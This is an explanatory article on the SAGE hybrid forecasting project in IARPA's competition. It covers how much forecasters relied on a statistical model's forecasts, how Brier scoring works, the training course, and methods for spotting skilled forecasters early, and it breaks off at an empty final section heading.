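# The SAGE team's research on combining human and machine forecasts

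## What SAGE was and how it was tested

SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events) was an online platform where members of the public forecast political and economic events, often after being shown a statistical model's forecast. A team led from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) built it for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a research programme that a US intelligence agency ran from 2017 to 2020. Hybrid forecasting combines human judgments with statistical or machine-learning models. The team wanted to know how far people follow a machine forecast, how to identify skilled forecasters early, and how much combining human and machine forecasts improves accuracy. It found that people mostly kept to their own beliefs, and that the combined system was modestly more accurate than a crowd without machine help.

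### The competition

The agency was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. In 2011 it had launched an earlier tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which several research groups put the same questions to crowds of forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate forecasts from their answers. One group, the Good Judgment Project, found that people who did well on past questions tended to do well on new ones. It called its best performers "superforecasters" and gave their judgments more weight.

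That tournament relied on human judgment, while another IARPA programme had explored automated prediction. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was meant to combine the two. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reproduces the August 2017 announcement, in which the competition's manager, Seth Goldstein, gave two reasons for doing so. A combination might be more accurate than either method alone, and it might let the intelligence services cover more questions. Wider coverage matters as much as accuracy, because human forecasters are scarce and a model can forecast any number of questions for which it has data.

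IARPA gave contracts to HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and a group led by the University of Southern California. HRL, a research company, planned a system that relied on incentives to keep its human participants engaged, according to its *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017). BBN's contract was worth $14.5 million, according to Raytheon (2018). Mesch (2020) reported for the university, in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, that only BBN and the university's Information Sciences Institute were still finalists by February 2020. IARPA's official programme page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, lists only those two as main contractors. IARPA had planned four years of work, but the programme ended in May 2020, after nearly three.

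Aram Galstyan, who directed ISI's artificial intelligence division, led the SAGE team. Its partners included researchers at Fordham, Stanford, Barnard College and the University of California, Irvine, as well as some small forecasting firms. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward of one of these firms, Predictive Heuristics in Seattle, built the part of the system that forecast numerical series.

Team members wrote the main papers about SAGE, but they did not control much of the test. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, evaluated the systems with two forecasting companies, Good Judgment Inc and Cultivate Labs. The programme supplied the questions and assigned forecasters to teams at random, so no team could win by attracting better people. The model forecasts had to come from an automated system. A team could fix bugs, but nobody could choose the data or tune the model by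 hand for a particular question. Teams sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before forecasters saw the question that depended on it.

For the 2019 season, each team could file up to 100 parallel sets of combined forecasts, 40 official and 60 experimental. Each set had one forecast per open question per day. Ten of the official sets had to keep the same settings all season, and the team could adjust the other 30. Teams could therefore try many ways of combining the same human and machine forecasts, so the score of a team's best set is the lowest of many attempts.

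### A question as a forecaster met it

*SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the closing price of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 11 January 2019. The question had three answer options: less than 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750 inclusive, and more than 21,750. Every question on the platform had two to five options, which could not overlap and had to cover every possible outcome. For numerical questions, the question writers set the boundaries based on past values of the quantity.

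The resolution rule appeared below the question and named the source and date that would determine the answer. It was followed by a chart of the index's past values. Some forecasters also saw a model's forecast, drawn as a green line continuing from the data with a shaded band around it, and the model's probability for each option. Forecasters set their own probabilities with sliders that had to add up to 100%, typed their reasons into a text box, and could read and reply to other people's reasons in a thread. They could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed. A leaderboard and digital badges recognized accurate forecasters.

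Many questions had no series of numbers behind them. One was whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019. For these questions, the platform could show a heat map of how often similar events had occurred, drawn from ICEWS, a database of coded political events. The map gave forecasters a base rate (how often such events ordinarily happen) but no forecast like the one they saw for the Nikkei.

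The data charts depended on software that matched a question's wording to a known data set and downloaded the latest figures, and this sometimes went wrong. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes a question on Iraqi oil production whose official figures appeared only in monthly PDF reports, which software could not easily read. The platform used a substitute series instead, and the chart placed Iraq's output in the wrong answer option.

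### How the model's forecast became a set of probabilities

The forecast that most people saw came from an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past. The letters stand for "autoregressive integrated moving average". If a series drifts, the model first replaces the values with the changes from one period to the next (the "integrated" part). It then predicts the next change as a weighted sum of recent changes and of its own recent errors:

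change now = constant + weights × recent changes + weights × recent errors + new error

An automatic routine chose how many past changes and errors to include and then estimated their weights, so the method complied with the ban on hand-tuning.

Such a model gives a single best guess of the value on the target date and a measure of how far off that guess is likely to be. To get a probability for each answer option, the team assumed that the model's errors are uncorrelated and follow a normal distribution. The possible values on the target date then form a bell curve centred on the best guess, and an option's probability is the share of the area under the curve that lies within its range.

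As an invented example, suppose the model's best guess for the Nikkei was 21,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The shaded band, which was meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, would run from about 20,020 to 21,980. About 18% of the curve lies below 20,550, 75% between 20,550 and 21,750, and 7% above 21,750, and these are the model's probabilities for the three options. A forecast for a more distant date usually has a wider band, with more of its probability in the outer options. The platform reran the model as new data arrived.

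A model of this kind uses only the data series, so an election or a central bank's announcement cannot affect its forecast until the numbers change. With monthly data, it might produce only one or two different forecasts while a question was open, whereas a person could follow the news in between. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* that SAGE differed from most experiments on machine advice, in which the machine is the better forecaster. On some SAGE questions, the machine was worse than the people it was advising.

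### The Brier score

The evaluators measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given to option i, and oᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (all the probability on a wrong answer). A forecaster who gives 70% to an event and 30% to its absence scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. An even split scores 0.5 either way.

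Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98). Reporting 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.6, because there is a 30% chance of being wrong and scoring the maximum of 2.

The plain score ignores the order of the options, which matters on questions like the Nikkei one. Suppose the index closes above 21,750. One forecaster gave that option 20%, the middle option 70% and the lowest 10%, while another gave 20%, 10% and 70%. Both score 1.14, although the first came much closer. The competition therefore used a variant for ordered options, which splits them into two groups at each boundary in turn, scores each two-way forecast, and averages the results. At the lower boundary the first forecaster scores 0.02 and the second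 0.98; at the upper boundary both score 1.28. The averages are 0.65 for the first forecaster and 1.13 for the second.

Because forecasting gets easier as the date approaches, the evaluators averaged the score over all the days a question was open, carrying each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. For example, if a yes-or-no question was open for ten days, and a forecaster held an even split for four days and then put 70% on the right answer for six, the score would be (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.18) ÷ 10, or about 0.31. When people came late to a question, the team filled in the missing days with the median score of their group. To compare people who had answered different questions, the team also used a standardized Brier score, rescaled within each question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

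### Two seasons with different crowds

The competition had two seasons. The second had more than twice as many questions, in line with IARPA's plan to double the pace over the life of the programme.

| | Season 1 | Season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting period | March to November 2018 | April to November 2019 |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average time open | 68 days | 87 days |
| SAGE forecasters | 559 active, of 1,939 assigned | 547 |
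| Pay | none for volunteers | $20 per weekly session, plus prizes |
| Questions answered per person | 14 (among the 326 people with at least five forecasts) | 55 |
| Average age | 43 | 37 |
| Share of women | 16% | 42% |

Volunteers for Season 1 came from blogs, websites and other forecasting platforms. According to a notice on the forecasting site GJ Open, interest was high, so IARPA extended registration and admitted a second group in mid-April. But of the 1,939 people assigned to SAGE who completed its opening questionnaires, 1,380 never made a forecast.

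Because activity was low, the evaluators began bringing in paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, on 2 May 2018. Beger and Ward count 39,140 forecasts from these workers in the data they analysed and 7,816 from volunteers, so the name "volunteer season" is only partly accurate. The evaluators put the paid workers in the group that saw no charts and the group that saw charts and model forecasts, but not in the group that saw charts alone. Pooling everyone would therefore mix the effect of the model with differences between paid workers and volunteers. Abeliuk and colleagues, whose study draws on this season, describe their participants as unpaid, so they presumably left the paid workers out.

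For Season 2 the organisers recruited all forecasters through Mechanical Turk and screened them for experience with long studies. Each weekly session required at least five forecasts, three of them updates of earlier ones where possible. Accurate forecasters could also win prizes of $50 to $200 in the middle and at the end of the season. These changes produced a much steadier crowd, but its members had less reason to care about the subject.

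### The groups, and two meanings of "control"

Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, the team's account of Season 2, describe how it divided its 547 forecasters at random:

- Condition B, the chart-only group (190 people), saw historical data and relevant news articles but no model forecast.
- Condition C, the model-shown group (158 people), saw the same material and the ARIMA forecast.
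- Condition D (199 people) could also adjust the model. They could switch to another type of model, change the stretch of past data it learned from, or set the centre and spread of the forecast themselves. Earlier experiments had found that people accept an algorithm's advice more readily when they have some control over it, and the team wanted to test this.

The evaluators also ran a human-only control group of 538 people from the same recruitment pool. This group used a separate platform with no data charts or model forecasts.

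The team's papers use "control" for different groups. In the 2020 paper by Abeliuk and colleagues, it means the chart-only group, so a difference between "control" and "treatment" reflects the model forecast alone. In the 2023 paper by Benjamin and colleagues, it means the human-only group, and a difference from that group could come from the model, the charts, the platform or the way the team combined the forecasts.

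Charts and ARIMA forecasts were available for only about a third of the questions in Season 1 and 177 of the 398 in Season 2. On the other 221 Season 2 questions, neither the chart-only group (Condition B) nor the model-shown group (Condition C) saw an ARIMA forecast. Although comparing these two groups is cleaner, averaging over the whole season understates any effect the model had on questions where its forecasts were shown.

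## How far forecasters followed the machine

Forecasters who saw the ARIMA model's forecast gave it little weight. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated from Season 1 data that, on average, 86% of a forecast came from the forecaster's own belief and 14% from the machine. SAGE never asked people what they thought before showing them the model's forecast, so the researchers used the chart-only group's forecasts to estimate those prior beliefs.

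### Estimating a belief that nobody recorded

The method adapts a formula that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 to describe how a group reaches a consensus. In DeGroot's model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions around them. The SAGE version has a single step and a single outside opinion, the machine's:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

Here x is the probability a person would have given without the machine, m is the machine's probability, and y is the forecast the person enters. The own-belief weight, α, is 1 for someone who ignores the machine and 0 for someone who copies it. Suppose a person would have given an event a 40% chance and the machine gives it 80%. With an α of 0.86, the person's forecast is 0.86 × 0.40 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 0.456, so the person moves 5.6 percentage points toward a machine forecast that is 40 points higher.

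Since x is unknown for any individual, the study treats the beliefs of the model-shown group as draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the chart-only group's forecasts at that time. If everyone then moves the same fraction of the way towards the machine, the group's average shifts towards m. Each person's distance from the average is multiplied by α, so the variance is multiplied by α². The team used maximum likelihood to estimate α, choosing the value that made the model-shown group's real forecasts most probable given both effects.

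The stand-in is reasonable because people were randomly assigned to the two groups and dropped out of them at similar rates. Beliefs and machine forecasts both changed while a question was open, so the team estimated α repeatedly in a moving time window. The window lasted a week or a quarter of the question's duration, whichever was longer, and the team discarded any window with fewer than four forecasts from either group. Two other ways of setting the window led to the same conclusions. For questions with more than two options, the team kept the probability of the correct option and combined the others.

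One question asked for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018. Early on, the group that saw only a chart and the group that could see the machine's forecast made similar predictions. Later the chart-only group moved towards the correct option, while the other group stayed closer to the machine's forecast and was less accurate as a result.

The spread of the forecasts gives a rough check on the average α. Across all questions, the mean variance was 0.073 in one group and 0.052 in the other. The published labels give the larger figure for the group shown the model, but the text describes variance falling under the model's influence, so the labels appear to be swapped. If α² is the ratio of the smaller variance to the larger (0.052 ÷ 0.073), α is about 0.84, close to the estimated 0.86. The two values are not fully independent, because the maximum-likelihood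 estimate already uses the spread.

### When people gave the machine more weight

The value of α varied somewhat around the average. The team tried to explain this variation with a regression, an equation that predicts α from several features of a question at once, using 526 estimates of α from different questions and time windows. The team also split forecasters into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their results on 126 other questions that had no charts or model forecasts, and estimated a separate prior belief for each half.

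The skilled half of forecasters gave the machine about 15% of the weight (a baseline α of 0.848), and the less skilled half gave it about 7% (0.932). These baselines are for an otherwise average question on which the machine did not support the answer the group already favoured. The figures below show how much the other factors raised or lowered α. Each is the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, except the figure for support, which is a yes-or-no factor.

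| Factor | Change in α | Probability of so large an effect by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine forecast further from the group's belief | −0.060 | below 1% |
| Machine supports the answer the group favours | −0.058 | below 1% |
| Machine more accurate than a larger share of the chart-only group | −0.031 | below 1% |
| Machine has a better record on past questions | −0.021 | below 5% |
| Question is harder for the chart-only group | +0.021 | below 10% |
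| Chart-only group disagrees more among itself | −0.011 | above 10% |
| Question is nearer its end | +0.002 | above 10% |

If a group puts 60% on an option, a machine forecast of 75% counts as support for the group's belief, but a forecast of 55% does not, even though it favours the same answer. Support raised the machine's share by about six percentage points, to 21% for skilled forecasters and 13% for the rest. Abeliuk and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more credit to information that agrees with one's existing beliefs. Their estimate of the bias is nearly twice as large for less skilled forecasters (0.076 against 0.044), but the difference is within its margin of error.

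People also moved a larger share of the way toward the machine's forecast when it was further from their own, especially when it supported the group's belief. In the version of the regression that separates the two cases, an extra standard deviation of distance lowered α by 0.094 when the machine supported the group's belief and by 0.037 when it did not. The paper's text understates this difference because it compares 0.037 with 0.057, which is only the additional drop when the machine supported the belief.

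The result on the machine's relative accuracy is more encouraging for hybrid forecasting. Forecasters gave more weight to the machine on questions where it turned out to beat most people, though they could not have known this while the question was open. Most of this effect came from the skilled half, whose weight on their own belief (α) fell by 0.046 for each standard deviation increase in the machine's relative accuracy. The fall for the less skilled half was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. Abeliuk and colleagues describe skilled forecasters as about four times as savvy, but their coefficients give a ratio of about three, and with a standard error of 0.013 on each, it is uncertain whether the two groups differ at all. The adjustment was also small, since skilled forecasters still gave 80% of the weight to their own belief when the machine's relative accuracy was one standard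 deviation above average.

For two other factors, question difficulty and uncertainty, the team's written conclusions don't match its regression coefficients. The regression links harder questions to slightly less reliance on the machine. The team reports this in its results, but writes in its discussion that people took the machine's advice when the task was difficult. It also reports that people, especially skilled forecasters, trusted the model more on uncertain questions. The coefficient for uncertainty points in that direction, but it was at best weakly significant, and neither half of the forecasters showed a clear effect when the team analyzed them separately.

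Together, these factors explain only about 17% of the variation in α. Many of the 526 observations come from the same question at different times, so they provide less evidence than 526 independent observations would.

### Anchoring and algorithm aversion

The team had designed SAGE with a different bias in mind: anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, even an arbitrary one. They hoped that showing people a statistical forecast would anchor them to an impartial baseline and limit wild guesses. Anchoring could also have made people rely too much on the machine. An average α of 0.86 is hard to reconcile with strong anchoring, though the team concedes that confirmation bias may have hidden a weaker form of it.

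Another possible explanation is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a machine after seeing it make mistakes they would forgive in a human. Forecasters in SAGE trusted the model less after it performed badly, but that is a sensible response, and SAGE had no human adviser with the same record for comparison. Abeliuk and colleagues think people treated the model much as they treat human experts, whose advice they also tend to discount. In Season 2 the team hoped that Condition D's adjustable model would reduce algorithm aversion, but forecasters rarely used the controls.

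### Would more trust have helped?

Giving the machine's forecast little weight is a mistake only if it deserved more. In the earlier example, the forecaster believed 40%, saw the machine's 80% and entered 45.6%. The average of the two forecasts would have been 60%. If the event happens, the forecaster's entry has a Brier score of 0.59, while the average has a much better score of 0.32. If the event does not happen, the entry scores 0.42 and the average scores 0.72.

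The team ran a simulation to see which case was more common. It started with the chart-only group's beliefs, used the regression to predict how much weight people would give the machine on each question, and calculated the resulting forecasts. Then it changed one coefficient at a time and recalculated the Brier scores. It did this separately for questions on which the machine had beaten more than half of the chart-only group and for the rest.

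Greater overall trust improved accuracy on the first set of questions and worsened it on the second, and the losses were larger than the gains. Relying more heavily on the machine's past record produced gains and losses of about equal size. A better sense of when the machine would be right would have helped. Confirmation bias strongly affected how much weight forecasters gave the machine but had little effect on accuracy. When a good model agrees with someone, that person is usually already close to the truth, so extra trust changes little. Agreement with a bad model does some harm because it draws people further in the wrong direction.

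Forecasters could therefore rely on the machine too little on some questions and too much on others while keeping the same α on all of them. Abeliuk was less careful about this in a March 2021 article by USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, saying that the team had expected people to over-rely on the models but found that they over-relied on their personal information. The simulation supports that description for questions on which the machine beat most people. For the other questions, Abeliuk and colleagues conclude in their paper that giving one's own belief a high weight was desirable unless people had strong reason to expect the machine to do better.

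By contrast, people clearly relied too little on advice in three earlier experiments, which *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarises. The advice combined the judgments of a crowd. It was better than most people's own forecasts and would have improved accuracy on average, but people revised their forecasts only about half the time.

### What else could produce a high weight

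An α close to 1 can mean that people distrust the model or are very sure of themselves. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that the SAGE data cannot separate the two. The difference matters for improving such a system because evidence about the model's record might reduce distrust, whereas overconfidence calls for work on people's own judgment. Someone who never looked at the green line would also have an α of 1.

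Members of the comparison group saw the same chart of past values and could extend the trend by eye, so the "own belief" in the formula already contains some of the information the model used. An α of 0.86 therefore measures the influence of seeing the model's forecast in addition to the chart, which is less than the total influence of statistical data on the forecasters.

The formula also assumes that everyone in a group gives the machine the same weight, but research on advice suggests that people differ. In the standard experiment, known as a judge-advisor system, people state a belief, receive advice and may then revise. Researchers calculate the "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves, which corresponds to 1 − α. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, note that its average is usually between 0.2 and 0.3, somewhat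 above SAGE's 0.14. But they reanalysed three studies and found three clusters of answers: some people ignored the advice, some adopted it outright, and others settled in between. The average can therefore suggest that everyone compromised a little, even in a group where people either ignored the advice or adopted it outright.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised and rarely adopted the advice in full, but responses varied widely across people and studies. In some studies, people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

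Judging by the variances, a fair number of SAGE's forecasters probably moved part of the way toward the machine's forecast. If a random 14% of them had copied the machine and the other 86% had ignored it, the group's average would have shifted just as far, but the variance could not have fallen below 86% of its original value, or about 0.063. The observed variance was 0.052. Another possibility is that the people with the most extreme beliefs were the ones who copied the machine, which would also have narrowed the spread.

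Abeliuk and colleagues leave open why people who could spot a good model were also more accurate. That ability may make people more accurate, or accurate people may be more engaged and so notice more about the model. The researchers also warn against applying their results to settings where the machine is much better or worse than the people using it.

### Experiments that recorded the first belief

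Two members of the SAGE team later ran experiments that recorded what people believed before they saw any advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events, gave them advice from different sources, let them revise their forecasts and asked which source they preferred. Participants favoured human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second of the two studies, they preferred a hybrid of human and algorithmic advice to either alone, whatever the subject.

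None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended on how far it was from a person's first forecast and how confident it was compared with that forecast. Some of what the SAGE study called confirmation bias may have been a response to the machine's confidence, because the study counted a machine forecast as supporting the group only if it was at least as confident as the group in the favoured answer.

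Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point to a conflict in earlier studies of trust in algorithms. When people had to predict an outcome from a set of cues, they preferred algorithms before receiving feedback on the results and human judgment afterwards. Studies of time series, the kind of data behind SAGE's charts, found the reverse. One possible reason is that researchers measured trust differently, using stated preferences in the first group of studies and how far people followed advice in the second.

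In the 2023 experiments, people received advice whether or not they wanted it. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), in the journal *Decision*, describes two forecasting experiments in which people first had to choose an adviser. They tended to choose the hybrid when it was available, but then revised their forecasts no differently from people who had chosen a human or an algorithm. Having hybrid advice available did not make people more accurate either. In a 2022 plan for a similar experiment, Himmelstein had predicted both a difference in revisions and an improvement in accuracy.

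When people were charged for advice, they asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask. This suggests that people have some idea of when they need help, much as SAGE's skilled forecasters had some idea of when the model was good. A fee does not necessarily make forecasters more accurate overall, because they also went without advice more often.

A more direct approach is to tell people how accurate the source is. Abeliuk and colleagues had recommended showing forecasters how accurate the model was likely to be on each question. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) have since tested a similar idea outside the SAGE project, in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*. Their participants expected advice from a human working with an algorithm to be more accurate than advice from either alone, but they didn't use it more. When the researchers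 stated each source's accuracy, participants used all the sources more and relied most on the most accurate one. A system like SAGE would have difficulty producing such figures early in a season, before many questions have resolved.

### Training people to weigh a model

To improve how people used the model, SAGE gave some forecasters a training course of about 30 minutes in their second active week. The course used cartoon characters and a story to teach probabilistic reasoning, briefly explain how the models worked, and show how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. The team randomly assigned people to the course or to a comparison group that read popular articles about forecasting with no tips on accuracy.

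After the course, the trained forecasters were more accurate (Cohen's d = 0.56). The average scores of the two groups differed by a little over half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually regard as a medium-sized effect. The team had also compared accuracy before the training to check that the trained group had not been better from the start. People who saw an animated version did better than those who saw a static one, and made slightly more forecasts per question.

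The team reported accuracy and activity but not how much forecasters relied on the machine's forecasts. Trained forecasters may have improved because they learned when to follow those forecasts, or because of the general lessons on probability.

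## How the team identified skilled forecasters

Besides training its forecasters, a forecasting system can give more weight to those who are already good, but it has to find them first. The Good Judgment Project ranked people at the end of a season, after about nine months and more than 100 questions, and promoted the top 2% to superforecasters. SAGE faced what computer scientists call the cold-start problem, because it received a new random group of forecasters each season and had to file combined forecasts from the start, before any question had resolved or anyone had a track record.

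In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used data from both SAGE seasons to compare two ways of identifying skilled forecasters: tests taken before forecasting begins, and accuracy on questions as they resolve. They analysed the 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts in Season 1 and all 547 paid workers in Season 2.

### Three measures of skill

A plain average of Brier scores is a poor measure of a person's skill, because the score squares errors and a few bad misses can dominate the average. The researchers therefore converted each score first:

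normalized accuracy = probit(1 − √(Brier ÷ 2))

The part in brackets undoes the squaring, which on a two-option question recovers the probability that the forecaster put on the correct option. For example, someone who put 0.8 on it has a Brier score of 0.08. Half of that is 0.04, the square root is 0.2, and 1 − 0.2 is 0.8. The probit function then finds the point on the standard bell curve with 80% of the area below it, so the normalized accuracy is about 0.84. Higher scores are better, with a forecast of 0.5 scoring 0 and a forecast of 0.2 scoring −0.84.

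The simple measure of skill standardizes these values within each question and averages them for each person. This corrects for question difficulty but not for timing, so people who forecast close to the deadline tend to look more skilled.

The hierarchical measure corrects for timing as well. It is a regression that splits the accuracy of each forecast into parts:

normalized accuracy = overall average + person + question + slope × log(time remaining) + error

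The "person" part is the estimate of skill. It shows how much better or worse someone does than an average forecaster would on the same questions at the same times.

The third measure comes from an item response model, a method from educational testing, where some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do:

normalized accuracy = expected accuracy at that time + λ × θ + error

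Here θ is the person's skill, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Expected accuracy rises along a curve as the deadline approaches, and its starting and final levels differ between questions. The model also estimates a separate λ for each question, which measures how informative the question is about skill. Suppose an average forecaster would put 50% on the correct option of a two-option question. A forecaster one standard deviation above average would put about 69% on it if λ is 0.5 and about 98% if λ is 2, so a good forecast is much stronger evidence of skill when λ is high. But the item response model can take an hour or more to run, while the hierarchical model takes seconds.

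To test whether skill lasts, Himmelstein and colleagues split each season's questions into those that resolved earlier and those that resolved later. People's scores in the two halves correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 in Season 1, depending on the measure, and at 0.54 to 0.66 in Season 2. The higher figures probably reflect better data, since the average person answered about four times as many questions in Season 2.

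### Tests before the first forecast

The team got an idea of what to test from earlier research. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, had linked accuracy in the Good Judgment Project to intelligence, open-mindedness and political knowledge. SAGE's Season 1 volunteers completed seven tests, with a total of 106 items, in an average of 51 minutes. For Season 2 the team cut the total to 36 items by keeping only four of the tests and shortening the political quiz from 50 questions to 15.

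The table shows how strongly each result correlated with the hierarchical measure of skill. It also gives each test's reliability (Cronbach's alpha), which is close to 1 when scores on the test's items are strongly correlated and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

| Test or trait | Correlation with skill, Season 1 | Season 2 | Reliability, Season 1 | Season 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing number series | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
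| Statistics and probability | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Word problems with tempting wrong answers | 0.22 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Completing visual patterns | 0.10 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Open-minded thinking (self-report) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking (self-report) | 0.17 | – | 0.85 | – |
| Political knowledge | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Overconfidence on the political quiz | −0.13 | −0.13 | – | – |
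| Education | 0.17 | −0.04 | – | – |

In Season 1, a combined intelligence score from the four reasoning tests correlated with skill at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on the measure. Together with age, gender and education, the tests explained 14% of the variance between forecasters in average accuracy in Season 1 and 11% in Season 2, after allowing for which questions people answered and when. These percentages do not cover the variation in single forecasts, which has many other causes, including luck.

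The small drop from 14% to 11% suggests that a third of the items did nearly as well as the full set. However, both the forecasters and the tests changed between the seasons, so the comparison is imperfect. Education was the most useful predictor among the volunteers but was useless among the paid workers, only 11% of whom had a bachelor's degree.

Some of the tests were too unreliable to settle much. The shortened political quiz had a reliability of zero, meaning that a right answer on one question didn't predict right answers on the others, so its weak link with skill is poor evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. Oddly, open-mindedness barely correlated with skill in Season 2, yet the team attributed to it 27% of the variance that the tests and demographics explained. Himmelstein and colleagues recommend tests of numerical reasoning for a cold start and are less sure about the others.

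### When track records take over

To find out how soon past performance predicts accuracy better than tests do, the researchers recalculated each forecaster's skill after every 10 resolved questions in Season 1 and every 20 in Season 2. Each time, they used the skill estimates, activity, tests and demographics to predict accuracy on a later set of questions. Past performance (skill estimates and activity together) was the stronger predictor in both seasons once about 20 questions had resolved.

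The predictions kept improving as more questions resolved. When 80 questions had resolved in Season 1, the predictions explained 57% of the variance between forecasters with the item response measure, 41% with the hierarchical measure and 34% with the simple one. After 200 questions in Season 2, the figures were 53%, 48% and 41%. The predictions improved more slowly in Season 2 because people had spread their forecasts over more questions. By the time 80 questions had resolved that season, the average forecaster had made 34 forecasts, compared with 203 at the same point in Season 1.

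Twenty questions is early to rely on a track record. In Season 1, a statistical criterion that penalizes complicated models did not clearly favour adding past performance until 60 questions had resolved. Until about 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than the skill estimate did. This was not true in Season 2, probably because the pay rules required everyone to be similarly active.

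Himmelstein and colleagues also tested their predictions on questions they had held back. In Season 1, predictions from the tests alone correlated with people's later skill at 0.22, and predictions from the item response measure alone at 0.41. In Season 2, the figures were 0.21 and 0.55. Adding the tests to the item response measure did not improve the predictions in either season, so the tests added little once forecasters had a track record.

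### Signals from behaviour and from the crowd

The number of forecasts is informative partly because good forecasters revise often. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) measured how often 515 members of the Good Judgment Project revised their forecasts and, separately, how far they moved each time. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has made three forecasts, with moves of 20 and 36 percentage points, or 28 on average. The average forecaster in the study made two forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and moved 11 points.

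Frequent revisions and small revisions were both signs of skill, but for different reasons. People who made small revisions had less to correct because their first forecasts were already more accurate. People who revised often started out no better than others but became more accurate as the question went on. Forecasters would not have improved simply by making their revisions smaller. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated final forecasts with every revision made smaller or larger, and found that the actual sizes were close to the best, though revisions 20–30% larger would have been very slightly better.

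*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed research on signals of forecasting skill. It collected 89 correlations between such signals and accuracy from 16 papers, and sorted the signals into five kinds. The median strength of the correlations was 0.23, but the papers differed in their forecasters, questions and scoring. To compare the signals fairly, Atanasov and Himmelstein ran a new analysis on a single data set. The data came from the same 515 people in the earlier Good Judgment Project, so the analysis did not test the signals further on SAGE's forecasters.

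The table gives correlations from that analysis, with signs changed so that a positive number means better accuracy. When a signal came from people's forecasts, the researchers measured the signal on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half.

| Kind of signal | Example | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Standardized Brier score | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the crowd | Closeness to the combined forecast | 0.60 |
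| Behaviour | Small revisions | 0.45 |
| | Frequent revisions | 0.32 |
| Personal traits | Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| | Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| | Advanced degree | about 0 |
| | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Agreement with the crowd is the most promising answer to the cold-start problem, because it can be measured before any question resolves. It is calculated like a Brier score, but with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. If the crowd's forecast is 70% and a forecaster's is 60%, the score is 2 × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.02. This works because the combined forecast is usually closer to the truth than most individual forecasts. Even when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only people's first forecast on each question, the correlation was 0.52. However, a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong gets a bad score.

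The 2023 analysis is less favourable to the item response model than the SAGE study was. In the Good Judgment data, the model's skill estimates correlated at only 0.30 with standardized Brier scores on the same questions, whereas in SAGE's Season 1 they had correlated at 0.78 with the simple measure. The best measure of skill may therefore depend on the tournament. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that the model is most useful when most people answer most of the questions, although Himmelstein and colleagues had argued that it worked well even when people answered few of them.

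It is also unclear how far these findings apply outside geopolitics and economics. SAGE's forecasters often had to research subjects they knew little about. Himmelstein and colleagues think past performance might be even more informative among people who know their field, but they had no data to test this. The review does include some evidence that credentials were not much help in medicine. Doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were no better than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would prove effective.

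### What it was worth to know who was skilled

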